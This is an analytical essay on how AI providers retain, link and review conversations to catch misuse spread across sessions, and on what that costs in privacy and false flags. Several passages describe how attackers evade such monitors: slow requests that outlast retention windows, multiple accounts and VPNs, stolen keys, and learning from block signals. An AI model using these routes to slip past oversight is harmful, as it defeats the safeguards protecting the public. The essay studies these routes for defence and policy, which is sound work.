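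A provider can keep different records for different periods. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. These periods apply to both its consumer and commercial products.

Some analysis doesn't require staff to read individual conversations. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts descriptions of the groups. Brown and colleagues considered periodic grouping of this kind too slow and expensive for live monitoring, so it is better suited to finding new patterns of misuse afterwards.

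### How long to keep it

OpenAI and Anthropic both use 30 days as a standard retention period. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, the interface developers use to access its models, for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced a 30-day rule on June 9, 2026 for business customers who previously had zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing them. Covered models are those that Anthropic considers a substantial step up in capability and risk. By November 2026 there were six, versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

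Anthropic's reasons for the rule are that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and that larger operations such as espionage show up only when its classifiers can "zoom out across many requests". This suggests that Anthropic runs some kind of monitor across sessions, but we can't tell from the policy whether that monitor resembles any of the published designs.

Keeping records for 30 days is long enough to catch many campaigns, but not those of a patient person. If someone asks for A, B and C at intervals of 20 days, the record of A will be deleted before the request for C arrives. A longer period would catch more of these people but also flag more honest users. The honest professional described earlier has a 1% chance in each session of producing each of four listed capabilities. With one session per working day, the chance of collecting at least three of the four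 is about 2% in a 30-day window and 53% in five months. Short retention therefore protects honest users from being wrongly flagged as well as from leaks.

The default retention period of thirty days also has exceptions. Both companies keep data longer when the law requires it, and OpenAI may also do so to protect its services or other people. Anthropic can keep flagged material for two years, even if the flag was a mistake.

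The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, not trade secrets. It allows companies to process personal data for legitimate interests, and its recitals give network security as an example. But Article 5 forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, so a provider must be able to justify the retention period it chooses. Willing (2026) therefore makes too broad a claim in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, which reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. Many of these customers do, however, have their own duties of confidentiality, which a provider's security reasons don't remove.

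### Which identity to file it under

An account can represent one person or thousands. If a company builds a chat application on a provider's API, all of its users may reach the provider through one key. A capability record for that key would soon mix parts requested by unrelated people. OpenAI therefore encourages developers to send a safety identifier, a stable label for the individual end user, with each request. This also makes it less likely that one person's misuse will cut off everyone else in the organisation. The label's reliability depends on the developer who supplies it.

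One person can also hold many accounts. OpenAI (2025) banned several accounts that it connected to one Russian-language operator working behind proxies, which hide where a connection comes from. OpenAI had seen the users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel, which suggested that the accounts belonged to criminal groups. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a ban on a cluster of accounts that probably originated in China and connected through VPNs. Investigators can evidently link some accounts, and in the Russian-language case evidence from outside the requests helped them. The reports can't show how many links the investigators missed.

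Isak and Dressman suggest that future monitors could link activity by identifiers that are harder to spread across accounts, such as IP addresses. But everyone in a university or an office may share an address, and one person with a VPN can appear under several.

A stronger option is to verify who customers are before giving them sensitive capabilities. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Mythos models as available only to approved partners, and Willing attributes the restriction to the models' capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Anthropic offers it more widely, with extra safeguards in those two fields. A security firm that keeps triggering the safeguards could use Mythos 5 instead, if Anthropic approves it as a partner.

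Verification makes new identities harder to obtain, which a defender needs in order to treat regular customers differently from newcomers. Sun and colleagues note that strong identity checks narrow the gap between accounts and the people behind them "at a cost in access and privacy". Large companies can presumably pass vetting more easily than students or independent researchers. Vetting an organisation also reveals little about what each of its employees will do.

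Attackers with stolen access can pass as a trusted customer. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A provider that scrutinised established customers less would also have scrutinised the thieves less, and the victim's ordinary work would have diluted the signs of the attack. The best signal is probably a sudden change in what the account does. The right response is to replace the key, since banning the customer would punish the victim.

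Resold access causes a different confusion, in which the provider may combine parts that went to different people. A reseller that serves hundreds of buyers through one account looks to the provider like one busy customer whose requests have little in common.

### Who may read it

Under Anthropic's standard rule for business customers, no employee can read a retained conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Many regulated businesses found this unacceptable. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that Microsoft effectively restricted internal use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule. Anthropic had warned in a risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026),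 that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI did not follow. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It works roughly as follows:

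1. The customer keeps prompts and replies in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys.
2. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic and look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
3. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies.
4. The customer's security team retrieves the case and investigates it with the customer's own records.

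*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a public beta opened in November 2026. On Amazon's Bedrock and in Google's version, the cloud company rather than Anthropic runs the monitor.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who may read it, besides automated systems | Who receives a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for covered models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | A few approved reviewers | Anthropic |
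| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI its category and severity |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage | The customer | The customer |

The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an industry body that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks, helped to set these terms. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight of its members worked with Anthropic to define who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look."

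Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement remained the default in November, despite Willing's headline that the company had dropped it. Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications until the new system was ready for them. Anthropic still ran its real-time classifiers on that traffic. Pogorelec writes that the older safeguards for zero-retention customers screened requests individually, so misuse spread over several sessions would have been harder to detect in the meantime.

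Customer-controlled storage works better against a rogue employee or a stolen key than against a dishonest customer. A bank that receives a flag about a rogue employee or a stolen key has the evidence and the motive to act. If the customer is the attacker, though, it receives the alert about its own misuse. OpenAI at least learns the category and severity, and can use them to decide on enforcement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* does not explain what Anthropic would learn. Eligibility checks presumably keep out many dishonest customers.

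Separate storage also makes it harder to link customers to one another. Anthropic argues that a provider must be able to correlate data "across time and accounts", but the announcement doesn't specify whether the monitor can compare different customers' accounts. Only a system that can make this comparison could detect someone who obtained A through one company's access and B through another's. The comparison would require some record, perhaps an embedding or a set of capability marks, to leave each customer's storage.

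The privacy guarantee also depends on software that outsiders have to trust. The monitor must read the text to judge it, no matter who holds the encryption keys. When OpenAI announced its system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not public. Neither company's announcement gives a recall or false positive rate.

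### What to do after a flag

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of a pattern that might reveal a cyberattack. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Someone whose job is to protect that company could ask the same questions, and a provider's customers include many more defenders than attackers.

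Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. Its monitor checks every account once a month and has a recall of 80%. A reviewer needs half an hour for each flag and can spend 130 hours a month on reviews.

| False positive rate per account | True flags | False flags | Flags that are correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 100,000 | 0.08% | 385 |
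| 0.1% | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 39 |
| 0.01% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 4 |
| 0.001% | 80 | 100 | 44% | 1 |

The table makes the stricter settings look better than they would be, since a higher threshold would normally lower recall too. It also assumes rates that published monitors don't come close to achieving. TwinGate, which matches requests by purpose, wrongly blocks up to 0.2% of harmless requests. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would block at least one request from about 18% of honest accounts that sent 100 requests each.

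If the provider automatically banned every flagged customer, a false positive rate of 1% would lead it to ban 1,250 honest customers for every attacker, and a rate of 0.01% would lead it to ban 12.5. It might accept the lower number to prevent a biological attack, but probably not to prevent spam.

Several stages of review can reduce false positives to a workable number. Suppose the first monitor flags 1% of honest accounts, and a stronger language model then reads the flagged records. If it clears 99% of the flagged honest accounts and keeps 90% of the flagged attackers, 1,000 honest accounts and 72 attackers are left for human reviewers. If the reviewers wrongly confirm 2% of those honest accounts and correctly confirm 90% of the attackers, the provider bans 20 honest customers and 65 attackers. The real result would probably be worse, because the honest accounts still flagged after one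 stage are likely to be the ones that most resemble attackers at the next.

The provider can respond more severely as the evidence improves. After the first flag, it should only send the record to the stronger model, which the customer would not notice. It could apply stricter thresholds to sensitive replies while an account waits for human review. If a reviewer confirms the suspicion, the provider can withdraw help with one subject, such as intrusion techniques, or close the account. A ban does not always keep users out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back, and in another case the company took steps to make it harder for banned scammers to return.

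Attackers can also learn from visible responses which requests get through. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, an attacker that learned only from whether each request was allowed or blocked had a success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one that did not adapt. A provider can reveal less by waiting and acting against the whole account later, but the attacker keeps the answers received in the meantime.

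Honest customers can't contest a decision without knowing what it was about. With a capability record, the provider could tell a customer which components it believes the account obtained, and the customer could explain why they needed each one. A reviewer would have to check the explanation against something outside the conversation, such as an employer or a contract for security testing.

Appeals are harder when the provider doesn't have the user's text. OpenAI's business customers can investigate an alert in their own systems and choose what to share if they appeal. That works for a company with a security team and good logs. But if the provider has deleted a person's text and kept only a score, there may be nothing left to check the score against.

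The law may also require human review. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and it mentions profiling. Losing access to a chatbot may not count as a significant effect, but losing a tool that one's job depends on might. At a false positive rate of 1%, careful human review would require hundreds of staff, and a reviewer who approved a flag every few seconds would add little protection.

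### Attacks that no single provider sees

Some people use several companies' models for one purpose. The Russian operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts that it apparently meant to run on other models. OpenAI could read the prompts, and another company may have seen the videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a Chinese influence operation and notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages.

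Companies already share some of what they find. After banning the accounts of a scam operation in Southeast Asia, OpenAI passed relevant indicators to industry partners and the authorities. Such indicators are typically technical traces, such as the addresses of servers that criminals use. Anthropic also shares intelligence with industry partners and the authorities where it considers this appropriate. Sharing helps other companies recognise a known group, but it happens after an investigation, so it wouldn't connect a request for A at one company with a request for B at another while the attack was still under way.

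To make that connection, the companies would need a shared identifier for each person and a shared record of what that person had obtained. This record would expose people far more than any one company's logs, and it would spread mistakes between companies. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, about 93% of the accounts on a shared list of unreviewed flags would belong to honest people, who could lose access everywhere at once. Sharing only confirmed cases would avoid most of this harm, but the companies would lose the early warning.

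Providers cannot monitor people who run open-weight models privately, and the best of these models can complete many split tasks. Strict data retention may drive honest customers away from providers. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are looking to open models and "sovereign AI" because they want guaranteed control of their data. If they leave, their former provider has less honest traffic to monitor, but the companies become responsible for detecting any internal misuse.

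### The case against keeping records

People tell chatbots things that they might otherwise tell only a professional. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compares these conversations to talks with a doctor or a lawyer, and writes that AI accounts may be among the most personally sensitive that people will ever have.

Monitoring across sessions goes further than storing conversations, because it tries to infer what a person has not revealed. It could infer a pregnancy, an illness or a plan to leave a job from a few seemingly unrelated questions. Honest people sometimes split a subject into separate questions to protect themselves. Someone leaving a violent partner might ask how to find tracking software on a phone, how to open a bank account that a spouse can't see, and how to leave town without telling anyone. A monitor could flag these questions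 as preparation for fraud, and the person asking has good reason to fear any record of them.

Linking accounts creates a similar problem. Many people keep one account for work and another for private matters, and a monitor that links the accounts removes a separation they chose. As a provider gets better at finding attackers who use several accounts, every customer can rely less on a pseudonym.

The errors also affect some users more than others. A toxicologist, a security tester or a journalist who covers extremism may trigger the same flag every month, while most customers never trigger one. These frequently flagged users may stop asking, move to a worse tool or lose access in the middle of a project. Error rates also don't count people who avoid a subject because they expect to be flagged.

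A collection of private conversations is also worth stealing. The criminals in Anthropic's threat report attacked software companies to reach their clients' data, and one breach exposed data from roughly 200 client organisations. Courts and governments can also demand stored text, and both companies' policies allow exceptions to deletion for legal obligations.

The best protections go mainly to large customers. OpenAI's zero data retention doesn't cover its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and Axios reports that Private Safety Processing doesn't either. Anthropic limits zero data retention to eligible APIs and certain business products. So an individual with a sensitive medical question gets less protection than a bank. Employees also gain less than their employers, because the provider can't read text that stays in the company's own storage, but the employer may still be able to.

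Defenders of monitoring have four main replies:

- **Keep data briefly.** This limits how much a thief or a court can obtain, and it also reduces accidental matches. It allows slow attacks, which may be acceptable, since delay is itself a cost to the attacker. The benefit shrinks if the provider flags many honest accounts and then keeps their text for years.
- **Store scores or capability marks instead of text.** This hides most of what a person wrote. But it prevents the provider from correcting old mistakes with a better monitor, and it can leave an innocent person with a suspicious record and no evidence to challenge it. Marks are better than scores in this respect, because they at least identify the accusation.
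- **Monitor only a few serious harms.** Twenty separate monitors, each with a false positive rate of 0.01% per account, could flag up to 20,000 of 10 million honest accounts. Two would flag at most 2,000. Anthropic's new system is aimed at serious misuse, and a published list of exactly what it looks for would let customers check that the list doesn't grow.
- **Let outsiders audit the system.** A log that reviewers can't alter shows who opened a conversation, and eligible organisations can obtain audit logs of access to their own data. Neither shows how often the monitor is wrong.

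The first three replies reduce the harm of a mistake, but customers can't judge whether the remaining harm is acceptable without knowing how often mistakes happen. An auditor could spend several months running test accounts that behave like honest toxicologists, security testers and journalists, and count how many the provider flags. The auditor could also sample real flags, with strict limits on access, and publish the share that reviewers overturned and how long each person waited. For customers with zero data retention, the auditor would need the cooperation of the company that holds the text.
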